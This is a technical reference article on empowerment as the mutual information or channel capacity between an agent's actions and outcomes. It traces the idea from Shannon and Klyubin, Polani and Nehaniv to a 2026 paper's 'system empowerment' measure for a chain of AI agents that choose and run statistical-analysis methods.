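# Mutual Information Between Actions and Outcomes as a Measure of System Empowerment in Human-AI Communication

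## Information, channels and the original idea of empowerment

In information theory, empowerment measures, in bits, how far an agent's actions can determine what the agent perceives afterwards. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for simulated organisms and robots, which an agent could try to increase when it has no particular task. A May 2026 paper applied the idea, under the name system empowerment, to chains of AI agents that pass a decision along until one of them executes it.

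Most of the mathematics comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which dealt with telegraphs and telephones. A small example shows how it works. A robot stands on a square grid, facing north. Its four actions are one step forward, back, left or right. Its sensor detects which cell it is in. If a wall blocks a step, the robot stays where it is.

### Entropy and mutual information

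For Shannon's purposes, a message matters only as one selection from a set of possible messages. What it means is, in his word, "irrelevant" to the engineering problem. A measure of information then needs nothing but probabilities, and the one he settled on is entropy:

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

The entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which action $A$ the robot takes. If all four actions are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify the action. If the robot goes forward half the time, back a quarter of the time, and left or right an eighth of the time each, the entropy is 1.75 bits. Asking "forward?" first, then "back?", then "left?" would identify the action in 1.75 questions on average. A robot that always goes forward has an entropy of zero.

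Now let someone see the sensor reading $S$. The uncertainty about the action that remains, averaged over the readings, is the conditional entropy $H(A\mid S)$. Subtracting it gives the mutual information:

$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A\mid S)$$

This is the average number of bits that knowing the reading removes from the uncertainty about the action.

Suppose the robot picks its four actions equally often. On open floor each action leads to a different cell, so the reading identifies the action and the mutual information is the full 2 bits. If there are walls in front of the robot and on its right, steps forward and to the right both leave it where it was. The reading still identifies the action when the robot moves, but half the time it stays in place, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether it tried to go forward or right. So $H(A\mid S)$ is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is 1.5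 bits. With walls on all four sides, the reading never changes and the mutual information is 0.

Mutual information is symmetric. $I(A;S)$ also equals $H(S) - H(S\mid A)$, so the action and the reading provide the same amount of information about each other. Scarlett (2025) offers this as an intuition in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, university notes on information theory, but adds that it may not be very intuitive. The symmetry matters for control because mutual information alone cannot show which of two variables influenced the other.

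Mutual information also differs from a count of how often two things match. Shannon gives the example of a line that carries 1000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. If the noise is so bad that the output has nothing to do with the input, half the digits still come out right by chance, but the line transmits no information. A line that turned every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0 would get every digit wrong and still transmit all 1000 bits a second, since anyone who knew about the inversion could undo it.

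### Context, sums and processing

Often an observer knows something before the agent acts: the layout of the walls, say, or the description of a problem. Call this the context, $K$. The conditional mutual information is

$$I(A;S\mid K) = H(S\mid K) - H(S\mid A,K),$$

the mutual information between action and reading for someone who already knows the context.

Conditioning on context can raise or lower the mutual information, so a value means little unless one knows what the context includes. If the robot is placed on open floor facing a random compass direction, an observer who does not know the heading sees every step as equally likely to end in any of the four neighbouring cells, and the mutual information is 0. If the observer knows the heading, the same readings carry 2 bits about the action. Conditioning has the opposite effect if the robot always faces north and follows an arrow on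 the floor that points each of the four ways equally often. The readings then carry 2 bits about the action, but the conditional mutual information given the arrow is 0 because the arrow already determines the action.

The chain rule says how information from several variables adds up:

$$I(A_1,A_2;S) = I(A_1;S) + I(A_2;S\mid A_1)$$

By the chain rule, the information that two variables carry together is what the first carries alone plus what the second adds once the first is known. The robot's action combines two binary choices, an axis (lengthwise or sideways) and a sign (plus for forward and right, minus for back and left). Suppose the walls are in front and on the left, and all four actions are equally likely. A robot that has not moved tried either forward or left, which differ in both axis and sign. The reading carries 0.5 bits about the axis, and the sign then adds 1 bit. If the sign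 is counted first, it contributes 0.5 bits and the axis adds 1. The total is 1.5 bits either way, so the chain rule alone does not determine how much of it is due to the axis.

The last of these tools is the data-processing inequality. If a third variable $Z$ depends on the action only through the reading (written $A \to S \to Z$), then

$$I(A;Z) \le I(A;S).$$

Processing the reading cannot add information about the action. If a display takes the robot's reading and shows only the robot's row, steps to the left and right on open floor look the same, and the information falls from 2 bits to 1.5. A display that only renamed the cells would lose nothing. The inequality applies only when the display gets all its information about the action from the reading, so it does not apply to a display with its own camera. For longer chains $W \to X \to Y \to Z$, Scarlett gives the version $I(W;Z) \le I(X;Y)$,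 which means that the two end variables share no more information than the two middle ones.

### Capacity

Everything so far depends on how often the robot picks each action. Capacity removes that dependence:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between its inputs and outputs that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. Here, the channel is just the table of probabilities $p(s\mid a)$ of each reading $s$ after each action $a$.

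For the robot with walls in front and on the right, choosing all four actions equally often yielded 1.5 bits. A different mix does better, because forward and right have the same outcome, which then occurs twice as often as each of the others. Shannon notes that two symbols a receiver cannot tell apart "act together like one symbol", and that the sender may divide the probability between them in any way. If the robot steps back a third of the time, left a third of the time, and spends the remaining third on forward and right in any mixture, the three outcomes are equally likely and the mutual information rises to $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits.

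| Robot's surroundings | Distinct outcomes | Mutual information, actions equally likely | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Walls in front and on the right | 3 | 1.5 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Walls on all four sides | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The gap between 1.5 and 1.58 bits is small, but it grows quickly with the number of redundant actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives this as the reason to prefer capacity, since mutual information under evenly spread actions is misleading when many actions lead to the same outcome. If an agent has a hundred actions and ninety-nine of them do the same thing, choosing evenly among all hundred gives 0.08 bits of mutual information. The capacity is 1 bit, which is right for an agent with two real options.

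Without noise, capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Noise lowers it. If the robot on open floor slips one time in ten and lands in one of the other three cells at random, its capacity falls from 2 bits to 1.37, a bigger loss than the two walls cause.

Shannon proved that a sender with a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below the capacity $C$, and that no code can do this at a rate above $C$. This guarantee applies over many uses of the channel, so a capacity of 1.37 bits does not mean that a single step of the slipping robot reliably delivers 1.37 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) includes the same caveat about its own use of empowerment.

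### The definition of 2005

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv set out the idea of empowerment in two papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment*. They wanted a single quantity that could underlie many specific ones, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, or the money in a person's bank account. They argued that each of these gives the organism more options. Othello players already use a crude version called mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

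Counting moves will not do in general. Several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Shannon's theory handles both complications, and this is why they borrowed it. The sequence of actions takes the place of the transmitted signal, and a later sensor reading takes the place of the received signal. The world in between is the channel. Empowerment over $n$ steps is the capacity of that channel:

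$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\,S_{t+n})$$

Here $A_t^n$ is the sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last action. The capacities in the table are the robot's empowerment for a single step.

Oddly, the agent in this arrangement is both sender and receiver. The psychologist James Gibson, whose account of perception the two papers otherwise follow, had objected to any use of Shannon's theory in this area, arguing that the world does not speak to anyone. Klyubin and colleagues reply that earlier work on control had applied the theory successfully without assuming that anyone intends to communicate. The reply seems sound, since the formula requires only the probabilities $p(s\mid a)$ and no information about intentions. Sender and receiver can also easily share a code, because they are the same agent.

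The companion paper fixes the endpoint at the agent's own sensors, so only effects the agent can perceive count, and it gives two examples to explain why. Turning a page with your left hand or your right gives the same result if you look only at the page, but different results if you also feel your hands. An action's effect is therefore undefined until someone specifies what to observe. In the other example, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect of this, you will never know that you have that control.

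An experiment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* shows how much empowerment depends on the sensor. An agent on an unbounded grid can step in four directions or stand still. Within five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits. An immovable box in the way lowers this slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it climbs as high as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position gives information about the agent's route. Removing the box's position from the sensor reading eliminated the whole gain, even though the agent could still push the box.

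Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining the agent without its controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A robot on open floor that always steps forward has an empowerment of 2 bits, although the mutual information between its actual actions and its sensor readings is 0.

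Empowerment also doesn't take goals or value into account. If an animal in a dark place can produce a flash and see it, the flash adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of earlier work on the idea, conclude that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that lies in a state with few options. A robot's charging station at the end of a narrow corridor would be an example of such a goal.

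Because mutual information is symmetric, the definition also needs a causal interpretation. Suppose an operator pushes the robot by hand and, each time, presses the button for the matching step on a disconnected control panel. The mutual information between the recorded buttons and cells could be as high as 2 bits, even though the buttons did nothing. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, which means setting the action independently of everything else and observing what follows. Recorded data can be used only if one can rule out a common cause and any influence of the sensor reading on the action.

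Later work extended the definition to account for context and feedback. Klyubin and colleagues average the capacity over the contexts an agent can recognise, and show that knowing the context never lowers it. This holds even for the robot that follows arrows, because its conditional mutual information is 0 as a result of how it behaves, and capacity does not depend on behaviour. In the 2005 version, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) instead adopts a version that lets the agent react along the way, and replaces mutual information with directed information, a related measure that counts only influence running forward in time.

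### When someone else reads the outcome

Suppose a person beside the grid can see the robot but not its controls, and let $Z$ be what she sees. The 2005 papers deliberately leave out what other agents perceive, but their mathematics can include it. Klyubin and colleagues allow any function of the variables downstream of the actions to replace the sensor reading, and the person's view is downstream of the actions, so one can calculate the capacity from $A$ to $Z$ in the same way. Because mutual information is symmetric, this capacity is also the most information, on average, that her view could give her about what the robot did.

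Her capacity can differ from the robot's. If she has only the display that shows the row, hers is 1.58 bits and the robot's is 2 bits. The neurosurgeon, by contrast, sees effects that the agent cannot.

Moving the receiver outside the agent introduces two difficulties that are absent from the original definition. First, she has to know the code. If she does not know which way the robot was facing, she cannot tell from its final cell whether it stepped forward or left, though the robot itself may know. Second, she learns only from what the robot actually does, so she receives the mutual information under its actual behaviour, which may be far below the capacity. Even that amount assumes she can extract everything her view contains, which real readers often cannot. However skilled she is, she cannot recover information that the channel loses. When the robot with two walls has not moved, she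 can infer that it tried to go either forward or right, but she cannot tell which from what she sees.

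## System empowerment defined for a chain of AI agents

The robot on the grid takes the steps it chooses, but in a chain of AI agents, one agent chooses and others carry out the choice, so the final result may depend little on the first agent's decision. In *Learning to Choose*, Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026) built such a chain to automate statistical analyses and defined system empowerment to measure how strongly the first choice determines the final result.

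The system works on mathematical models with uncertain inputs, such as a model of how far a loaded beam bends. It does two kinds of task. Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs account for most of the variation in the output, and uncertainty quantification estimates the output's mean, its spread and the chance of extreme values. Each task has many competing methods. In sensitivity analysis, for example, Sobol indices divide the output's variance among the inputs, Morris screening gives a rougher ranking of the inputs, and Chatterjee coefficients use ranks instead of variances.

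### From a choice to a result

Before the first round, a group of agents turns the user's request into a context vector with eight entries, including the number of inputs, the number of model runs the budget allows, the precision the user wants, and which methods are feasible. The vector stays the same for the whole session. The system then repeats five steps, which the paper calls operators, until the result is good enough or it reaches the round limit.

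| Operator | Carried out by | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strategist, Critic | Context vector, history | Choice of method |
| Implementation | Study Agent, Refactor Agent, Inspector | Choice, previous program, code templates | Program |
| Execution | Execution Runner, Debugger | Program | Numbers, plots, logs |
| Evaluation | Advisor | Results, context vector, history | Reward, diagnosis |
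| Register | Ordinary code | Choice, program, results, reward | Longer history |

For a beam model with four uncertain inputs, the Strategist, a language model, proposes Sobol indices, and the Critic checks the proposal against fixed rules and the recent history. The Study Agent identifies which parts of a code template need changing, and the Refactor Agent changes them. The Inspector uses a checklist to check that the code uses the right class from the software library, has matching parameters and saves all outputs. The Execution Runner, which is ordinary code, runs the program. If the program crashes, the Debugger writes repair instructions. The Advisor scores the result out of 100 and writes a diagnosis. The Strategist reads the diagnosis and the updated history before choosing again.

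This is a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which a system repeatedly receives a context, picks one option from a finite set, and gets a reward for that option only. So if the program implements a different method from the one the Strategist chose, the policy credits the reward to the wrong method.

### Definition 1

The paper's Definition 1 reads

$$\text{Empow}_{\mathcal S}(s) = I(A;O\mid s), \qquad s = (\mathbf{x},\mathcal{H}).$$

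The pipeline $\mathcal S$ consists of the implementation and execution steps, in order. $A$ is the choice of method, $O$ is the result of running it on the user's model, $\mathbf{x}$ is the context vector, and $\mathcal H$ is the history so far. Evaluation comes after $O$, so a mistaken score does not change the current round's value, though it may affect later choices.

An action is one entry from the menu. For sensitivity analysis, an entry combines an estimator, a surrogate model (an approximation of the user's model that takes less compute to run), a way of allocating the budget and a way of treating the outputs. For uncertainty quantification, an entry has six parts. It is less clear whether settings such as the sample size belong to the action, because the Strategist's proposal includes them but the Advisor prescribes them from the second round on.

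The outcome is everything the Execution Runner collects, but the definition does not specify how finely to record it. Two methods that estimate the same indices will usually give results that differ in the later decimals, so someone with the full output might be able to tell almost any two choices apart. If the record shows only whether the result reached the target score, the mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit.

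In the paper's general formula for empowerment, the receiving end of the channel is the agent's next state. Definition 1 uses $O$ instead, on the grounds that $O$ is "the only component that varies with the action choice". That isn't quite right, because the register also adds the choice itself to the history. The substitution is still necessary, because the next state would record the choice and so reveal it perfectly. The mutual information would then be just as high even if the program had nothing to do with the choice.

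### Dropping the maximum

Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues begin with the 2005 formula, which maximises mutual information, but omit the maximum from their own definition. Their definition gives effective empowerment, the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. Capdepuy (2010) draws the same distinction between potential and actual information flow in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*. Effective empowerment depends on how the system chooses its actions as well as on the chain, while the maximum, called capacity, depends only on the chain.

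The agent with a hundred actions, ninety-nine of them equivalent, shows how much this matters. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* compares an even choice with the best possible one, but other ways of choosing are just as easy to work out:

| How often the agent takes the hundredth action | Effective empowerment | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (all actions equally often) | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
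| 10% | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The agent's options are the same in every row.

In the paper's second example, the agent has two actions per step and can fall into a state it never leaves. Over five steps there are 32 sequences of actions, and most end in that state. Choosing evenly among the sequences gives about 0.2 bits of mutual information, while the capacity is 1 bit. The menu in *Learning to Choose* is also a product of several lists. Early in a session, when the policy chooses almost evenly, system empowerment therefore depends partly on how many entries produce the same result. Adding a redundant entry to the menu can lower system empowerment but never lowers the capacity.

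Learning has a larger effect. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action, so

$$I(A;O\mid s) \le H(A\mid s).$$

Suppose there are five methods with unmistakably different results, and every agent in the chain does its job perfectly. If the policy chooses evenly among the methods, system empowerment is 2.32 bits. If it picks one favourite 80% of the time and splits the remaining choices evenly among the other four, the value falls to 1.12 bits. If it always picks the favourite, the value is 0. The agents perform equally well in all three cases, and the chain's capacity stays at 2.32 bits. The policy is designed to follow this progression, from nearly even exploration to a preference for methods that have earned high rewards.

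They note that system empowerment is zero when a system always selects the same method, however reliable the individual steps are, so they added a check that warns the Strategist when a new choice is too similar to the last one. Low values also need careful interpretation, because they can mean that the chain garbles choices or just that the policy rarely varies its choices.

Some bandit rules involve no chance. The paper explains one selection by an upper confidence bound, a rule that picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. Ties aside, a policy that strictly followed this rule would have a system empowerment of 0 in every state $s$, even while exploring. Thompson sampling, which the paper also mentions, draws at random, so its system empowerment can be positive.

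### Why the context must stay fixed

Suppose half the users bring models with few inputs and half bring models with many. The policy picks Sobol indices for the small models and Morris screening for the large ones. The chain is broken, so the same program runs whatever the policy picks, and the results differ only in whether the list of inputs is short or long. Choice and result still match perfectly, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. Within either group, neither the choice nor the result varies, so the mutual information is 0.

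The correct value here is 0, because the choice had no effect. But a perfect chain would also score 0 under this policy, because the choice never varies within a group. Fixing the context therefore removes the spurious bit, but the result doesn't show whether the chain works.

Leaving out the context can also hide real influence. Capdepuy gives the example of an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The agent sets one input and the environment sets the other, each choosing 0 or 1 equally often. The mutual information between the agent's input and the output is 0 for someone who sees only the output, but 1 bit for someone who also knows the environment's input. Similarly, suppose there were two equally common kinds of problem, and each of two methods converged on a different kind and failed on the other. If the policy picked between the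 methods at random, each would converge half the time overall, so the choice would seem to make no difference, even though it would determine whether the policy converged on any given problem.

Many cases lie in between. In another of Capdepuy's examples, an agent is equally likely to be at either end of a row of three cells, and it can move left, move right or stay. Its capacity is 1 bit if it knows which end it is at and 0.58 bits if it does not. Knowing the context never lowers a capacity, but it can lower a value that is not a capacity, as in the example of the small and large models.

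### The problem description or the full state

Definition 1 conditions on the full state $s$, which includes the history. Elsewhere, including in the argument for the check on repeated choices, the paper writes $I(A;O\mid \mathbf{x})$, which conditions on the problem description alone. The two values can differ greatly. Suppose only two methods are feasible and a strict rule prevents the policy from picking the same one twice in a row. The history then determines the next choice, so the value given $s$ is 0. Given only the problem description, each method is equally likely, so the value is 1 bit if the results are distinct.

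Averaging over histories, the chain rule gives the exact difference:

$$I(A;O\mid\mathbf{x}) - I(A;O\mid\mathbf{x},\mathcal H) = I(\mathcal H;O\mid\mathbf{x}) - I(\mathcal H;O\mid\mathbf{x},A)$$

If the history affects the outcome only through the choice, the last term is 0. Conditioning on the problem description alone then gives a value at least as large, and the difference is the information the history carries about the outcome.

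In this system, though, the history can also affect the outcome in other ways. The Refactor Agent starts from existing code, and the implementation operator takes the previous round's program as input. The Inspector is meant to ensure that the new program depends only on the new choice. The paper says in one place that this approximates the independence the bandit needs, and in another that it guarantees that independence. "Approximates" seems more accurate, because the Inspector is a small language model that works from a checklist.

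The Advisor's settings can also create a misleading link between actions and outcomes. Suppose sessions start with Morris screening on small samples and move on to Sobol indices on large ones, and the estimates improve only because the samples grow. Conditioning on the problem description alone would attribute that improvement to the choice of method. Conditioning on the history as well prevents this, because method and sample size then no longer change together from round to round.

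The drawback of the full state is that a long history rarely occurs twice, so ordinary records contain only one choice and one outcome for each $s$. The two versions are the same only in the first round of a session, when the history is empty.

### When the number shows cause and effect

Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues write that their measure shows how strongly choices determine outcomes. Mutual information alone does not justify that claim, because it is symmetric in actions and outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity assumes complete control over the input. The analyst sets the action probabilities, so nothing else can drive the actions. Definition 1 instead takes the probabilities from the policy, and anything that influences the policy may also influence the outcome.

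One can drop the maximum and still have a causal measure. Salge and colleagues describe causal information flow, due to Ay and Polani, which uses a given set of action probabilities $q(a)$ but obtains the outcome probabilities by intervention. For the chain of agents it would be

$$\sum_a q(a)\sum_o p(o\mid \hat a,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(o\mid \hat a,s)}{\sum_{a'} q(a')\,p(o\mid \hat a',s)},$$

where the hat marks a choice that an experimenter imposes. Maximising over $q$ gives the capacity. If $q$ is the policy's own distribution, the formula gives the same number as Definition 1 provided that, within each state $s$, the choice varies independently of everything else that affects the outcome.

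As specified, the system meets this condition because the policy's only inputs are the context vector and the history, so the choice varies only by chance once both are fixed. In practice, the Strategist writes the method and its settings into a single report, which the later agents read. If the Strategist tends to ask for more samples whenever it picks Sobol indices, the effect of the samples will be counted as part of the method's effect, even within one state.

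An experimenter could separate the two by drawing the method at random and holding the settings fixed. This would also help with the ambiguous zero, because the imposed choices would vary even if the policy always chose the same method. The authors propose a similar experiment as future work, in which they would force the first method of a session to be Sobol, Chatterjee or Morris in turn. Their aim, however, is to see whether the policy ends up in the same place regardless. The first-round results would be outcomes under intervention, which the formula requires.

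### Feedback and directed information

Everything so far concerns a single round. Over a whole session, choices respond to earlier outcomes, and the mutual information between all the choices and all the outcomes wrongly counts that response as control.

Suppose the chain is broken again, and each result is good or bad at random, whatever the choice. There are two methods and two rounds. The system picks its first method at random, keeps it if the result is good and switches if the result is bad. The two choices therefore reveal whether the first result was good, so the mutual information between choices and outcomes is 1 bit. This bit comes from the first result's influence on the second choice, since the choices have no effect on the results.

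The information theorist James Massey introduced directed information in 1990 to deal with feedback of this kind. For a session of $n$ rounds it is

$$I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,O_i\mid O_{1:i-1}),$$

where $A_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ choices. Each term is the information that the choices made so far carry about the current outcome, for someone who already knows the earlier outcomes. Ordinary mutual information has the same sum with $A_{1:n}$ in every term, and so lets later choices count towards earlier outcomes. In the example with the broken chain, both terms of the directed information are 0.

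The missing bit turns up in the other direction. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* uses a conservation law, which for choices and outcomes reads

$$I(A_{1:n};O_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n}) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};\,A_i\mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

The last sum measures the influence of outcomes on later choices, which the paper calls plasticity. Any system that changes its choices in response to its results has some plasticity, including a bandit algorithm, which is designed to adapt in this way. The plain mutual information over a session therefore includes both the system's control over outcomes and its learning from them.

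Capdepuy defines empowerment with feedback as the maximum of the directed information. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* also covers a single agent with a given way of behaving, which requires no maximisation. This case is the closest counterpart to Definition 1 for a whole session.

Capdepuy also separates context from feedback. Context is what the agent knows before it uses the channel, and feedback is what it learns while using it. By that standard, an earlier result is context for Definition 1, which looks at one round at a time, but feedback for a measure of the whole session. The chain rule connects the two views. With the problem description held fixed throughout, each term of the directed information splits in two:

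$$I(A_{1:i};O_i\mid O_{1:i-1},\mathbf{x}) = I(A_i;O_i\mid A_{1:i-1},O_{1:i-1},\mathbf{x}) + I(A_{1:i-1};O_i\mid O_{1:i-1},\mathbf{x})$$

If the history consists of past choices and outcomes, the first part is the system empowerment of round $i$, averaged over histories. The second part is the information earlier choices give about the current outcome, for example because code from a previous method is still in the program. Summing Definition 1 over the rounds omits this second part, so the total can be less than the directed information but never more.

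Directed information does not rule out common causes. If the type of problem drives both the choices and the results, as with the small and large models, the directed information is positive even though the choices have no effect on the results. Capdepuy therefore also gives a version that conditions every term on the context. Interpreting that version causally still requires the choices to vary independently of whatever else affects the results.

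## The statistical and communicative components

Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues write that system empowerment "decomposes naturally into two components". They attribute the statistical component to a policy that learns which methods give good results, and the communicative component to the mechanisms that keep the chosen method intact until it runs. Their whole design follows this division. The Strategist, Critic and Advisor support the first component, while structured messages and checks between agents support the second.

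### The argument for two components

The argument starts with an idea from psychology. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that seeks empowerment as pursuing both controllability, meaning that its actions have reliable effects, and variability, meaning that its actions and their effects cover a wide range. Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues apply this to the choice of a statistical method. They argue that a method has a strong causal influence on the outcome if it consistently gives convergent, interpretable results, but not if it often fails or doesn't suit the problem. A system therefore needs a policy that learns which methods work for the problem at hand.

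Each agent works from what the previous one produced, so if any of them misreads or ignores its input, the result no longer depends on the choice, however good it was. The policy then also credits the reward to the wrong method. The paper concludes that learning and faithful transmission are both "necessary conditions for high system empowerment". It recommends, as a general rule for such systems, pairing an exploration policy with guarantees of good communication.

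Independent evidence supports the premise about handoffs. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that turned a technical product report into advertising copy in three steps. GPT-5 compared the final advertisement with the report and scored the drift from 1 to 10. The researchers found drift throughout, whichever report they started from, and suspect that this happens because the later agents never see the original. This score does not measure mutual information, though. If every advertisement exaggerated its report in the same way, the drift would be large, but a reader could still work out which report each advertisement came from.

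### How the policy learns

The statistical component is the contextual bandit, which learns from the Advisor's score. A program can earn up to 35 points for running without critical errors and producing all expected outputs, up to 35 for accuracy, up to 15 for avoiding local faults such as missing values or negative variances, and up to 15 for efficient use of model runs, time and memory.

Because the menu has too many entries to try each one several times, the policy fits a single linear model to the features of the entry and the problem. A good score for one entry therefore also raises the estimates for entries that share parts with it.

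The usual measure of a bandit policy's performance is regret, the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. If the best of five methods averages 80 points and the others average 60, a policy that chooses evenly among them loses 16 points a round on average. A policy learns, by the paper's definition, if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which means that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

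Sessions are short, so Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues add a stricter condition that, given the history, the expected reward of the next round should be at least as high as the current reward. The system tests this by comparing each score with the one before, so it uses a single score in place of the expected one. The condition is also too strict when scores are noisy. If the best method scores 70 or 90 with equal probability, a policy that always picks it violates the condition after every 90, because the expected next score is 80. Trying an unfamiliar method after a good round will often violate it too, so the condition favours settling on one method early.

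### An exact split

The paper assigns the two components to different parts of the system, but it gives no formula that divides the number between them. An exact split is possible, and the following derivation is this reference's own. Let $C$ now stand for the program (the code) that finally runs, rather than for capacity. Suppose that, within a state $s$, the choice affects the outcome only through the program. Then

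$$I(A;O\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid C,s) - I(A;C\mid O,s).$$

The first term is the variety of choice, which is the uncertainty about the method before the policy draws it. The second is the information lost between choice and program, which is the uncertainty about the choice that remains once someone has read the program. The third is the information about the choice that the program contains but the outcome does not. None of the terms can be negative, so system empowerment is the variety of choice minus two losses.

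The proof takes three steps. By definition, system empowerment is $H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid O,s)$, so it is enough to show that $H(A\mid O,s)$ is the sum of the two losses. The definition of conditional mutual information gives

$$I(A;C\mid O,s) = H(A\mid O,s) - H(A\mid C,O,s).$$

Someone who knows the program learns nothing more about the choice from the outcome, because the choice affects the outcome only through the program. Therefore $H(A\mid C,O,s) = H(A\mid C,s)$, and rearranging gives

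$$H(A\mid O,s) = H(A\mid C,s) + I(A;C\mid O,s).$$

The assumption is reasonable for this system because the Execution Runner receives only the program. If the program crashes and the Debugger has it repaired, $C$ is the repaired version.

The loss between choice and program is the term closest to the communicative component. The variety of choice is the only term that depends on the policy alone, but it measures how much the policy's choices vary, not how good they are. What the outcome fails to show belongs to neither component, and it can be large. In the paper's test on a function with 15 inputs, the estimators broadly agreed on the six inputs that mattered most. If they always agreed and the recorded outcome were only that list, system empowerment would be 0, even if the policy varied its choices and the chain made no errors.

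### Two methods and several chains

Suppose the menu has two methods, Sobol indices and Morris screening. The table gives the three terms in bits for different chains and policies. Anyone could tell the two methods' results apart in every row except the fifth.

| What the chain does | How often the policy picks each | Variety of choice | Lost between choice and program | Not shown by the outcome | System empowerment |
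|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the chosen method | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs the other method one time in three | 50/50 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Always runs Sobol | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always runs the other method | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs the chosen method, but both give the same recorded result | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs the chosen method | 95/5 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
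| Runs the other method one time in three | 95/5 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.02 |

Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues write that drift that decouples the chosen method from the method that runs reduces the mutual information to zero. This is true if the method that runs is independent of the choice, as when the chain always runs Sobol. Drift that depends on the choice leaves some information, and so, usually, does occasional drift. For example, a chain that swaps the two methods one time in three still carries 0.08 bits.

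That is very little for a chain that runs the right method two-thirds of the time, and the effect on learning is similarly severe. Suppose Sobol averages 80 points and Morris 60. With these swaps, choosing Sobol yields 73.3 points on average and choosing Morris 66.7. The policy would still rank the methods correctly in the long run, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 6.7. Because the number of trials needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, the policy needs at least nine times as many. But the paper's sessions on the 15-input function lasted five rounds each. This supports the paper's claim that a policy needs faithful transmission to learn, at least when the errors are random.

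The chain that always runs the other method is a harder case for the measure. It scores a perfect 1 bit although the chosen method never runs, for the same reason that a line that inverts every digit loses no information. The policy can still learn that choosing Morris earns 80 points, so it keeps choosing Morris while Sobol runs each time. The scores are good, but the archive records them under the wrong method, and a user who reads the strategy report will think Morris produced them. If someone then repaired the chain, the policy would go on choosing Morris and the scores would fall to 60.

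In the paper's account, the communicative component requires the choice to arrive unaltered. System empowerment requires only that different choices lead to distinguishable results. Checking whether the right method ran requires comparing the program with the choice and counting the matches.

One limitation of the split is that the loss between choice and program depends on the policy as well as the chain, so it can't serve as a fixed rating of the chain. In the last row, the chain makes the same errors as in the second row, but the loss is 0.27 bits instead of 0.92, because a policy that nearly always picks one method has little variety to lose.

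### Learning against variety

The conflict between learning and system empowerment is more serious. With five distinct methods and a faithful chain, system empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 0 as the policy moves from choosing evenly among the methods to always choosing one. If that method is the best, the loss also falls, from 16 points a round to 0.

This is a general result for problems with a single best method. Suppose that there are $k$ methods, that the best one leads the others by at least $\Delta$ points on average, and that the policy loses $r$ points a round. The policy can then pick other methods in at most a fraction $\varepsilon = r/\Delta$ of the rounds. As long as $\varepsilon$ is no more than $(k-1)/k$, system empowerment, averaged over the rounds, is at most

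$$h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\log_2(k-1),$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $\varepsilon$. If the five-method policy loses only one point a round, for example, the limit is 0.39 bits. As the loss approaches zero, so does the limit. Any policy that learns in the paper's sense therefore drives its own average system empowerment towards zero on such a problem.

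This can happen quickly in the system itself. When it received a beam problem that was already in the archive, the policy explored less, immediately chose the method that had worked best before, and scored 91.

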